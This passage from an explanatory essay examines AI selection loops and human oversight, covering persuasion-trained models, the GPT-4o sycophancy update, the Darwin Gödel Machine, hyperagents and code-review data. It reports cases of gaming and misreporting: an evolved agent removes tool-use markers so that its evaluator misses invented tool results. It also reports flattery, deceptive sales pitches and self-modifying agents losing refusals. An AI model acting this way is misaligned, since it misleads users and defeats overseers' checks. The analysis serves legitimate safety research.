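| Elections: unsupported numbers | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media: unsupported numbers | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media: unsupported numbers | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

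One of the trained model's sales pitches described a watch case as silicone, which the product description did not mention. Its post about a bombing gave the death toll as 80, while the article gave it as at least 78. The audience members saw only the competing messages, so they could not tell that these details were invented, and real shoppers reading an advertisement often can't either.

The effect looks more dramatic in El and Zou's summary than in their table. The summary reports 188.6% more disinformation on social media, which is Qwen's rise from 1.7% to 4.8%, and omits the fall in Llama's rate. It also pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these numbers come from different training methods. The method that increased sales by 6.3% increased misrepresentation by 5.7%.

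The researchers did not train a comparison model on randomly chosen messages, so some of the change may come from the extra training itself rather than from competition. GPT-4o flagged more of Qwen's sales pitches after training even though they hardly won more often, which hints at this. But the increase was only about four flagged pitches out of 1,024 and might be due to chance.

The researchers repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town. The trained models won by similar or larger margins. Misrepresentation again increased, by an average of 18%, as did populist language, by an average of 19%. But unsupported numbers in election speeches did not increase on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. So the side effects depended on who was in the audience, even though the same model played every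 member.

In one test, real people compared pitches from Llama before and after training with text feedback. They preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, which is close to the simulated shoppers' 55.9%. The choices came from only 38 people and 49 pairs of pitches, so they are weaker evidence than 925 independent choices would be. The test measured only preference, not whether people noticed false claims or would have punished the seller for them later. El and Zou accept that real users might do so, because they can draw on knowledge from elsewhere, and suggest repeating the training with human feedback.

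These results make it plausible that selecting for audience approval increases deception, and they show that an instruction to be truthful doesn't reliably prevent it. They provide little evidence of how large the effect would be with real customers.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The update made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

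OpenAI had trained the update with an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so rewarding approval can also reward agreement. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that separated the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

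Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, but none tested specifically for sycophancy. The company also gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers, whose job was to talk to the model and form an opinion, said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update despite the testers' concerns because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

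The user trial was a poor check on the training because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. A model that had learned to win approval by agreeing with people would likely do well in that trial. The testers' objection was vague, but it was more independent evidence than the trial results.

By Sunday, April 27, early use and user feedback had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Human oversight failed to prevent the release but corrected the problem within days, partly because OpenAI still had the old version and users could easily recognise flattery. A fault that users could not see in their own conversations, such as slightly worse medical advice, might have lasted much longer.

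OpenAI said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when user trials look good, and would give more weight to hands-on testing. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would put more weight on long-term satisfaction.

### Do millions of clicks amount to human judgement?

Jiang and colleagues describe each click, or failure to click, as a small piece of human feedback. In their view, an ad that thousands of people have seen has in effect received thousands of ratings, which together are less noisy than the opinions of a few paid annotators. This view has some merit, because a small group of experts may have unusual tastes, and advertisers want to know how the public will react.

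A larger audience makes the comparison of click-through rates more precise. With a million views each instead of 2,000, the text with a true click-through rate of 3.3% would almost certainly beat the one with 3.1%. But someone who clicks on an ad for a silicone watch case has not considered whether the case is silicone, so more clicks add no information about that. If the claim is false but attractive, a larger audience makes it more likely to win.

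People who click also don't know what their clicks will be used for. Nobody asks them whether future ads should resemble the one they clicked, or whether clicks are a sensible thing to maximise. They can only click or not click, so they can't say, as an editor could, that a misleading headline will attract readers but is still unacceptable.

One could object that this would also disqualify ordinary markets, where customers choose products and nobody reviews the criterion. But a purchase is a better judgement than a click, which people make before they have paid for or used anything. Buyers pay for a product and live with it, and they can return it, complain or shop elsewhere next time.

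In *The sterile society*, Yong, Groome and Tan (2026) go further and argue that AI systems update their own criteria for success from users' behaviour, without human intervention. They expect this to make entertainment, news and advice more and more alike. Their article offers an argument and examples from other fields, not new measurements, and its description of AI fits neither of the two company cases well. Meta's researchers chose click-through rate and kept it as the target throughout. OpenAI's staff decided to add the thumbs-up signal, and they could withdraw the result. In both cases people were responsible for the criterion, and the system learned which texts satisfied it.

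Those people could choose a measure closer to considered judgement, such as whether customers keep a product or whether users are still glad of some advice a month later. The delay gives people time to discover that a claim was false, but a loop that waits a month for each score can complete only twelve generations a year.

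## What changes when the thing being selected is an AI system?

When a selection loop selects among coding agents, each agent can help write its successors, which a program that packs boxes cannot do. A coding agent consists of a language model and ordinary code, and it can edit code, including its own. An edit that makes it a better programmer may also make it better at editing itself. Researchers call such an agent self-modifying. Its edits can also change the records that the evaluator uses to score it.

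The idea predates the language models that made it practical. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are infeasible in practice. For example, a tool for running tests seems useful for a coding agent, but whether it helps depends on the language model's training and the task. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), agents instead make a change first and then test on a benchmark whether it helped.

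### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Each candidate was an agent made of a language model and the Python code around it, which included the prompts, the tools and the order of the steps. The agents could rewrite this code but not the model. The first agent was deliberately simple, with one tool for running commands and an editing tool that could only display or overwrite whole files.

Zhang and colleagues ran separate searches on two benchmarks. SWE-bench asks an agent to resolve reported problems in real Python projects, and Polyglot consists of smaller programming tasks in several languages. The parent of each new agent comes from an archive, and the chance of choosing an agent is proportional to

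1/(1 + *e*^(−10(*a* − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + *n*),

where *a* is the share of tasks it solves and *n* is the number of working children it already has. An agent that solves half the tasks and has nine children gets a weight of 0.05. An agent that solves only a fifth but has no children gets almost the same, 0.047. This gives weak agents a chance to become the ancestors of strong ones.

Next, OpenAI's o1 model reads the parent's code, the log of a task the parent failed, and the results of the hidden tests for that task. The model suggests one general improvement, and the parent makes that change to a copy of its own code. This modified copy, the child, then attempts ten tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and on SWE-bench the best agents attempt 200 in total. Every child that runs and can still edit code enters the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent. On SWE-bench,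 only about half of the children met this standard.

The SWE-bench search ran for 80 iterations, which took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. The best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the tasks used for selection, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. Nearly a third of the apparent gain disappeared on the broader test, as expected when a loop picks the highest of many noisy scores. The SWE-bench result was not corrected with a broader test and is probably somewhat too high as well.

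The edits were the kind human engineers also make. Agents gained tools for viewing part of a file or replacing a single passage. They also began to attempt a task several times and have a language model choose the best attempt. Making several attempts improves the score partly by using more computation on each task.

Zhang and colleagues also ran three reduced versions of the system to find out which parts mattered.

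| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always uses the best agent as the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The first agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always edits the newest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

In a version where the first agent made every change, the loop still selected better agents, but their improvements could not help with later edits. This version achieved 19 of the 30 points gained on SWE-bench and 14 of the 24 gained on Polyglot. Ordinary selection therefore accounts for most of the improvement and self-modification for perhaps two-fifths, though even this share is uncertain. The full system cost more than twice as much to run as the version without self-modification. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot gave similar results, averaging 40.7%, but the reduced versions appear to have had one run each.

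The evolved code sometimes worked with other language models. The code evolved on SWE-bench raised the score of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model than the one used in the search, from 19.0% to 59.5%. The code evolved on Polyglot raised the scores of two Claude models by little more than one point each. The Polyglot search used OpenAI's o3-mini to attempt the tasks, so its edits may mostly have made up for that model's weaknesses.

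### How an agent removed the markers of tool use

Zhang and colleagues also used the system to look for an agent that would prevent made-up tool results. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a very long text to work from, it sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result without using the tool. In one example, it reported that six tests had passed, although it had not run any. The researchers ran the search for 150 iterations and tested each agent on three SWE-bench tasks.

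The agents' code put markers in the log whenever the agent used a tool. The evaluator searched the model's own text for those markers, which would appear there only if the model was imitating a tool call. An agent could earn one point on a task by avoiding such imitations. If it did, it could earn a second point by using real tools in every call to the model, so the highest possible average was 2.

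One descendant scored 1.67 legitimately. Its ancestors had improved the records of real tool use, and agents in its lineage had then tried various fixes, such as deleting a supposed tool result from the output when no tool had run.

Another descendant scored a perfect 2.0 after only two edits. The second edit removed the markers, which the agents had instructions not to change, and recorded tool use in a different format. The evaluator could no longer find any imitated markers, so it reported that the problem was gone, even though the model could still invent tool calls.

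A comment in the new code describes the change as a move to a "structured format". Programmers often make changes like this to tidy their code, so the edit may not have been an attempt to cheat. Selection would favour it either way, and any offspring of this agent would inherit the code without the markers.

Zhang and colleagues hid the checking functions from the agents after finding that agents gamed the score more often when they could read those functions. Hiding them was not enough, because the agents could still rewrite the code containing the markers that the functions relied on. It would be better for the sandbox to log every command it runs. The evaluator could then compare the model's claims with that log, which no edit to the agent could change.

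The researchers discovered the trick because they examined how the agent had got its perfect score. The archive helped, since it records every edit and which agent it came from. The other safeguards were sandboxes, time limits and monitoring of the agents' performance and code. No person approved edits before they took effect, but the researchers read through logs and edits to check whether any agent had stored the answers to particular tests. This was a real possibility because o1 had access to those tests when it suggested improvements. They found no sign of this, and no harmful or malicious behaviour.

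### Meta's hyperagents

The Darwin Gödel Machine never changes the step that decides what to improve. In that step, o1 analyses failures using a prompt that people wrote for coding. The design also relies on selecting for the same skill that self-modification requires. If the benchmark tested poetry instead, the agents might write better poems without getting better at rewriting their own code.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tried to remove this limit in *Hyperagents* (2026). The lead author is the same, and the work was done largely at Meta. A hyperagent is a single program with two parts. The task agent does the work, and the meta agent proposes and makes changes to the whole program, including itself. The first meta agent's only instruction was to modify any part of the code.

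The researchers tested the system on coding and two other tasks. In one, the agent reads a research paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In the other, it writes reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. The table gives the median test score from five runs of 100 iterations.

| Version | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
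| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |

The rise from 0.0 to 0.710 on paper decisions overstates the improvement in judgement. The starting agent scored zero because it gave its answers in the wrong format. A version that accepted nearly every paper was right about half the time, so the fairer comparison is between about 50% and 71%. The 71% is still higher than the 63% scored by an AI reviewer that people designed for an earlier project.

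The hyperagents' advantage over the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine was not statistically significant in either task. The clearer result is that they worked without the human adaptation. On the full Polyglot benchmark, they improved from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain similar to the original Darwin Gödel Machine's, which started with a better agent.

In the robot experiments, the agents practised writing rewards for walking forward, then were tested on writing rewards for a new task, raising the robot's body as high as possible. The rewards from hyperagents almost always made the robot jump, whereas those from the hand-adapted system often made it stand as tall as it could.

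Some meta agents also improved how they worked. They added code that tracked scores across generations and a memory file where they noted, for example, that one version had been too harsh on papers and a later one too lenient. In one case, this code flagged that the system was accepting 99% of papers, and the next correction raised accuracy from 49% to 63%.

### Did the hyperagents get better at improving?

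A higher score on paper decisions could come from a better task agent, a better meta agent or both. To tell which, Zhang and colleagues moved hyperagents from the earlier runs to a new task, grading solutions to math olympiad problems. They stopped the meta agents from changing and gave each 50 iterations to produce a better grader.

The first meta agent produced a median improvement of 0.0. The evolved hyperagents produced graders that matched the experts' grades 63% of the time. Moving only the evolved meta agent gave an improvement of 0.620, while moving only the evolved task agent gave 0.100, so nearly all of the benefit came from the meta agent, the part that makes the changes. This is good evidence that a system can improve its own method of improvement and apply the improved method to a new task.

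However, the graders again scored zero at first because their answers were in the wrong format. The meta agents may have partly carried over a reliable habit of noticing and fixing that kind of failure. They had less effect on a grader that already worked. When the researchers began with ProofAutoGrader, which people had designed for these problems, 200 iterations raised its accuracy on the full benchmark from 56.1% to 60.1%.

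People still controlled the selection. The hyperagents could not change the evaluator, the tasks, the language model or the number of iterations. In the main experiments they could not change the rule for choosing parents either. Zhang and colleagues kept these parts fixed for safety, to prevent agents from gaming the evaluation and to make the runs comparable.

In a separate experiment, the agents could change the rule for choosing parents. The system began by choosing parents at random, and in every run the agents replaced this with a version of a standard method that balances good scores against untried options. The agents' rules averaged a test score of 0.491, compared with 0.428 for random choice and 0.532 for the human-written rule. None of these differences was statistically significant.

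### ASI-Evolve and the parts of an AI model

The language model itself stayed the same in both of these projects. *ASI-Evolve* (Xu, Mi and colleagues, 2026) applied selection to things that go into building such a model, searching for better model designs, data-cleaning methods and reinforcement learning algorithms.

The loop resembles AlphaEvolve's, with two additions. The language model can consult a collection of relevant notes, and a separate step turns each experiment's long logs into a short report, which goes into the archive for later rounds. The reports matter more here than in a search for packing rules, because a single experiment can produce thousands of measurements and take tens or hundreds of hours on specialised chips.

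The search for model designs started from DeltaNet, a human-designed alternative to the standard mechanism language models use to relate the words in a text to each other. DeltaNet needs less computation on long texts. The system produced 1,350 candidates, of which 105 beat DeltaNet. The best was ahead by 0.97 points, which Xu and colleagues describe as nearly three times the gain from recent human work. The data-cleaning methods raised the average benchmark score by 3.96 points. The best learning algorithms beat GRPO, a widely used method, by up to 11.67 points on AIME24, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, so the largest difference was about three and a half problems.

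Xu and colleagues call this a closed loop for AI self-improvement, though people supply the task, the evaluation procedure and what the researchers call "human prior knowledge". For the model designs, this knowledge consisted of about 150 notes drawn from 100 research papers. The notes sped up the early rounds and, according to the researchers, did not limit what the system could find later.

The loop as described also has no step that trains a new version of the language model that writes the candidates. Someone would have to apply the discoveries to the next model, as Google did on a small scale when it used AlphaEvolve to shorten Gemini's training.

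### What the laboratories report

AI companies say their models already help build their successors, but these claims are harder to assess than a published experiment. According to The Decoder's *Meta's hyperagents improve at tasks and improve at improving*, the Chinese company MiniMax released a model, M2.7, that reportedly improved its own training process over more than 100 autonomous rounds, and OpenAI said its coding model Codex 5.3 had significantly sped up its own development.

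In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February. Claude leads this work under human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and their ratings may overstate how much another version of the same model contributed. The figure also does not measure who decides which results to keep.

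### Losing safety along the way

A self-modifying agent may lose good behaviour that nobody is scoring. If the benchmark counts only solved programming tasks, an edit that makes the agent more willing to carry out a harmful request does not lower its score.

Selection is only one of the ways agents can change. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of evolution in a mathematical model. In Darwinian evolution, individuals keep the behaviour they inherited and the successful ones multiply. In Lamarckian evolution, individuals also learn and pass on what they have learned. In what Lo and Zhao call agent-directed evolution, individuals produce several variants of themselves, evaluate them and keep the best. An AI agent can become less safe through any of these processes, and the remedy depends on which one caused the change.

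Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, studied agents that changed their model, memory, tools or workflow. They call unintended harmful changes "misevolution" and found examples in all four types of change, including in agents built on leading models of the time. Agents that had built up memories of earlier tasks became less likely to refuse harmful requests. Others wrote tools with security weaknesses and later reused them. In one scenario, a customer service agent remembers that refunds led to good ratings, so it starts offering refunds that customers have not asked for.

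In the refunds example, the agent learns from memory. It has one line of experience, and no loop chooses between competing versions of the agent. An agent that trains on its own output changes through training. The workflow experiments are closest to a selection loop, because a program tries different arrangements of model calls and keeps those that score well.

*Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) reports a similar loss of safety in Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, the same models that El and Zou trained to persuade. Models trained to follow certain rules drifted towards breaking them when repeatedly put in situations where doing so brought higher rewards. In groups, successful violations spread as other agents imitated them. This resembles selection in that successful behaviour becomes more common, but it needs no evaluator to decide which agents to copy.

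These experiments show that good behaviour can weaken after training has ended. They are weaker evidence about loops like the Darwin Gödel Machine, where the model's weights are frozen and the main causes of change are edits and selection. Running two loops with the same number of edits, one that picks parents by score and one that picks them at random, could isolate the effect of selection. The edits would be the cause if agents' compliance with harmful requests rose equally in both loops, and selection would be the cause if it rose only in the first.

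### More search towards the wrong target

Lo and Zhao's model also shows what happens when agents direct their own search with a faulty evaluator. In each generation, a proportion *f* of the population chooses action A and the rest choose action B. With probability *p*, A is the right choice and only those who chose it have offspring. Otherwise only those who chose B do. The population grows fastest in the long run when *f* = *p*. For any other *f*, the growth it loses in each generation, measured as a logarithm, is

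*p* ln(*p*/*f*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*)).

Suppose *p* is 0.8 and the population starts at *f* = 0.5. The loss is 0.193, so the population's growth factor is about 18% below the best possible. With a correct evaluator, the agents move towards 0.8 and the loss falls to zero. If the evaluator has the wrong target and rewards agents for getting close to 0.3, they improve just as steadily by its measure. But the true loss rises to 0.534, and the growth factor ends up about 41% below the best possible.

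If each agent generates and tests more variants of itself, the population reaches the wrong target sooner. Lo and Zhao find that natural selection can eventually correct the error, though it may be slow, because real success still determines who has offspring. When agents are selected by benchmark score instead, the error isn't corrected unless somebody checks the agents in real use.

The model has only two actions and involves no experiments with AI systems, so it cannot show how quickly a real agent would go wrong.

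### How far has the loop closed?

In the three research systems, people still decide what counts as better.

| System | What the system can change | What people keep fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's prompts, tools and workflow | The language model, the benchmark, the choice of parents and the prompt that asks for improvements |
| Hyperagents | All of the agent's code, including the part that proposes changes | The language model, the tasks, the evaluator and, in the main experiments, the choice of parents |
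| ASI-Evolve | Model designs, data-cleaning methods and learning algorithms | The task, the evaluation procedure and the starting knowledge |

None of the three has permission to rewrite its evaluator. The agent that removed the markers didn't either, but it changed what the evaluator could detect. Checking whether an evaluator is fixed therefore requires looking at everything it depends on, including logs that the candidate's own code produces.

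*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes other systems of this kind. Gödel Agent can alter its own program while it runs, and Live-SWE-Agent improves its tools while working on a task. The Huxley-Gödel Machine evaluates an agent by its whole line of descendants. This addresses a weakness of the simpler loops, since an agent with a good score does not always make edits that lead to further improvement.

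The gains would compound if each improvement made the next one easier, so that progress sped up. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, the developers' announcement, states that the system improves more as it receives more computing power. This does not show that the gains compound, because a search can keep improving with more computing power and still slow down.

The most direct test of whether gains compound comes from the olympiad grading task. Zhang and colleagues let hyperagents from earlier runs continue to modify themselves for 200 iterations and compared them with hyperagents that started from scratch. The experienced hyperagents reached 0.640 and the new ones 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant. Strongly compounding gains should have produced a much larger gap. Experience had helped a lot when the meta agents had only 50 iterations and could not change, but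 the new hyperagents nearly caught up once they could modify themselves for longer.

Lo and Zhao's theory also gives a reason to expect diminishing returns from search alone. In their model, adding variants always speeds up adaptation, but even on the easiest problems the benefit grows only with the logarithm of the number of variants. On harder problems the benefit approaches a ceiling.

These results come from systems with frozen language models, and a loop that also trained better models might behave differently. Each cycle would include a training run, which takes much longer than editing a few files. However, ASI-Evolve shows that parts of the work can already be automated.

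Zhang and colleagues state that their experiments do not establish self-accelerating improvement. Progress levelled off within a few hundred iterations. They suspect that the fixed tasks and fixed evaluator may be responsible, and suggest letting both evolve with the agents. That might restore progress, but it would also give the agents control over the parts that people had kept fixed to stop them from gaming the score.

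## Does human oversight weaken when selection is automated?

People who run a selection loop still write and check the criterion, inspect candidates, and decide whether to use a winner and when to stop. Those who think automation weakens oversight argue that it makes each of these jobs harder to do well or easier to skip. Some parts of this argument rest on measurements, and others on reasoning alone.

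| Human decision | How automation could weaken it | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting candidates | There are too many to look at | Measured in code review |
| Writing the criterion | People who don't understand the winners can't see what the criterion left out | Loss of understanding measured in learners; effect on criteria only argued |
| Deciding whether to use a winner | Good past scores make people stop checking | Partly measured, in experiments and among users of a coding agent |
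| Checking the criterion | Nobody looks again while scores are rising | Long-standing faults measured in two benchmarks |
| Stopping | A competitor may carry on | Mostly argued |

Most of the measurements come from ordinary programming with AI tools, not from selection loops. They are still relevant because AI has greatly increased how much work programmers are supposed to check.

### More code than people can review

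In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company set its engineers a target of using AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by the number of merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed set of changes to a shared program, which is merged into the program, normally after a colleague has reviewed it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

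The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI. The total number of pull requests had roughly tripled, but the number of reviewers had grown by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while about half still got an approval without comment. The share that received automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but approved about twice as many without comment as before.

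Evidence from other projects is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examines 2,135 open-source code repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, the same as in early 2024. The share was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests that did, but this gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor. For accounts that submit pull requests in bulk, the share reviewed by people was below 30%.

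The number of comments per thousand lines fell much more. By June 2026 it was 36% of the early 2024 rate for pull requests with signs of AI use and 46% for the others. Each line of code probably gets less scrutiny, but reviewers aren't necessarily paying less attention. Someone who writes five comments on 500 lines, instead of five on 250, has halved their comment rate without doing any less work.

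*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests made by a person working with AI closed without any explicit review. Contributors with little responsibility for a project got their AI-assisted changes approved faster than its core members did. But *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code. He and colleagues found that AI-written pull requests got about 9% more human comments than similar ones by the same developer. So people can be quite thorough with the AI code they do review, even while a growing share gets no human review.

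### Why flat merge and revert rates prove little

He and colleagues checked whether the company's code had got worse. The share of pull requests that developers merged drifted down from 91% to 85%, which the researchers describe as essentially flat. The share that undid an earlier change fell slightly.

Either careful or careless review could produce these results. Suppose 100 changes include one that breaks the product immediately, in a way no reviewer could have foreseen, and five with subtle faults that will cause trouble a year later. Careful reviewers find the five subtle faults, and the developers fix them before merging. Careless reviewers approve all 100 changes as they are. In both cases the merge rate is 100% and the company soon reverts one change, but careless review also leaves five subtle faults in the product.

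Automated reviewers may also have caught faults that people missed, or people may have skipped only the trivial changes. He and colleagues accept that their measures miss defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain. They claim only to have evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

A more direct test would be to plant known faults in some pull requests and count how many the reviewers find. Bodkin and colleagues describe a similar proposal for AI laboratories, in which testers have an AI system try to sabotage research and see whether the laboratory's normal oversight catches the attempt.

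### More code but few extra releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for sharing and managing code. The study compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. With all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, developers recorded 180% more sets of code changes, but they worked on only 50% more projects and published 30% more releases.

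Demirer and colleagues attribute this gap to the work that people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They estimate that AI's output is a poor substitute for this work, so producing more code helps less and less unless people also do more of it.

This is some evidence that people are not letting everything through, since releases would otherwise probably have risen much faster. But it does not show that they inspected the code well. Developers may never have intended to release much of it, and the study has only indirect measures of quality. Companies also have a reason to remove the human steps, because those steps are now what limits output.

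### Winners that people no longer understand

Even specialists had to run experiments to understand one of FunSearch's packing rules. When nobody understands a winning program, it is harder to notice that the selection criterion left something out, and so harder to improve the criterion.

Delegating the work may weaken oversight further. Bodkin and colleagues cite the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who argued in 1983 that automation can make a system harder to supervise because the people in charge lose their skills. They also cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026) with developers learning a new programming library. Using AI left the developers worse at understanding the library's concepts, reading code and finding errors, and on average it did not save them a significant amount of time. The developers were learners, so the experiments do not show that experts lose skills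 they already have.

People at AI companies describe something similar in their own work. OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Bodkin and colleagues also point out that Anthropic can count Claude as leading a piece of research when a person approves the output, even if that person doesn't understand it.

None of this research measures whether people who understand less write worse criteria. The selected programs can also be easy to understand. Google's engineers could read the short scheduling formula that AlphaEvolve produced, and anyone who wants simple programs can make simplicity part of the score.

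### Trust built on past scores

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's recommendations without checking them properly. Bodkin and colleagues cite experiments, published by Mosier and colleagues in 1996, in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less of this bias.

Some of this trust is reasonable. If an evaluator has picked good winners for months, checking the next one looks like a waste of time. But past success may come from weaker selection. In the earlier example with a rare flaw, a team that always chose from ten candidates would have good reason to trust its evaluator. If that trust led the team to choose from 10,000 instead, almost every winner would be flawed.

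Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how trust grows among users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, which by default asks the user to approve each action. New users let it run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people who had used it for 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users.

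Anthropic infers that experienced users now watch the agent and step in when something goes wrong, instead of approving each step. This is plausible, and watching may well be better than clicking "yes" hundreds of times a day. The programmer Simon Willison argues for having software approve the agent's actions, because people who must keep clicking "OK" stop paying attention. The security newsletter Resilient Cyber reports that users approve 93% of the agent's requests, though most may have deserved approval.

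The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of vigilance than it looks. A user who approves every step can correct the agent by refusing a request, but loses that option after switching approvals off, so some of the extra interruptions may replace refusals. People also interrupt for reasons that have little to do with oversight, and in 17% of interruptions the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who reach 750 sessions and those who gave up after 20 may also have differed from the start.

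Anthropic also looked at agents that other companies had built with its models. People were involved in some way in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex ones. Anthropic used Claude to classify these actions, and the company could not see any checks made outside its own systems. If the figures are right, human involvement is lowest on the tasks that are hardest to check afterwards.

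### Criteria nobody rechecks

Many organisations use the same benchmarks, so a benchmark's faults should have a good chance of being found. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real programming problems that OpenAI released in August 2024. It comes from the larger SWE-bench collection, which the Darwin Gödel Machine used to select its agents. Three experts had independently reviewed each problem to remove unfair ones.

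OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 of these problems. OpenAI chose problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, so they were not a random sample. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them (about 82). These faults had gone uncorrected for about 18 months. For example, one test required a function called "get_annotation", a name that the problem description did not mention.

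The 59.4% fault rate applies only to the 138 audited problems, and faulty problems are likely to be common among those that a good model keeps failing. The 82 problems known to be faulty are 16% of the benchmark's 500. The audit was also poorly suited to finding tests that accept wrong solutions, since models would usually pass such tests and the problems would not have been among the 138. Faults of this kind are especially dangerous in a selection loop because they let bad candidates reproduce.

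OpenAI had also found that leading models could recall details of some problems or their solutions from training. It stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended another, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew that recommendation within eight months. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public problems as suspicious, and only those received a closer review. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 problems (27.4% of the benchmark) to be broken, while human engineers judged 249 (34.1%) to be broken. The true number could be higher if the filter missed any broken problems.

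The best score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If between 27.4% and 34.1% of the problems were broken, solving every sound problem would have earned a model at most 72.6% or 65.9%. So at least 8 to 14 percentage points of the top score came from broken problems. For 9.4% of all the problems, the engineers thought the main fault was tests that checked too little, so an incomplete solution could pass.

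The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

Before OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, progress on the benchmark had slowed, raising the question of whether the models or the tests were at fault. When a selection loop exploits its evaluator, the score keeps rising, so reviewers don't see a slowdown that might lead them to question the evaluator.

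### The cost of stopping

Two companies might both prefer to check their loops carefully, but each may worry that the other will use the time to get ahead. Some of what a company loses by checking can be measured, such as the candidates that Vesper gave up to allow for inspection. Anthropic has predicted that human review will become the bottleneck in AI development if people can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

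It is harder to show that competition makes companies weaken their oversight. The company that He and colleagues studied routed work around human reviewers and eventually let software approve many changes, but it did so in response to its own target and a flood of new code. There is no evidence that a particular competitor forced it to.

There is also evidence that companies will sometimes accept the tradeoff. OpenAI stopped much of its research after its agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI and Anthropic have also promised independent evaluators access similar to employees'. Bodkin and colleagues note that neither promise includes testing whether staff understand what they build. They think competitive pressure could weaken any voluntary arrangement, and that the best protection would be rules that bind all the competing laboratories.

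### The case for overseeing the evaluator instead

The best reply to these worries is that people never did this job very well and are giving it up for a more useful one. In He and colleagues' study, even before the company set its target, 11% of pull requests got no human review and reviewers approved about half without comment. Human judges also apply standards that nobody has written down.

A written criterion applies to every candidate the same way. Other people can read it, argue about it and test it, and correcting a fault in it improves every later decision. When Coolblue decided how heavily to penalise low forecasts, it made a judgement about its business that would otherwise have been implicit in thousands of separate choices. A manager who spends a week setting that penalty probably has more influence on the result than one who spends the week reviewing candidates.

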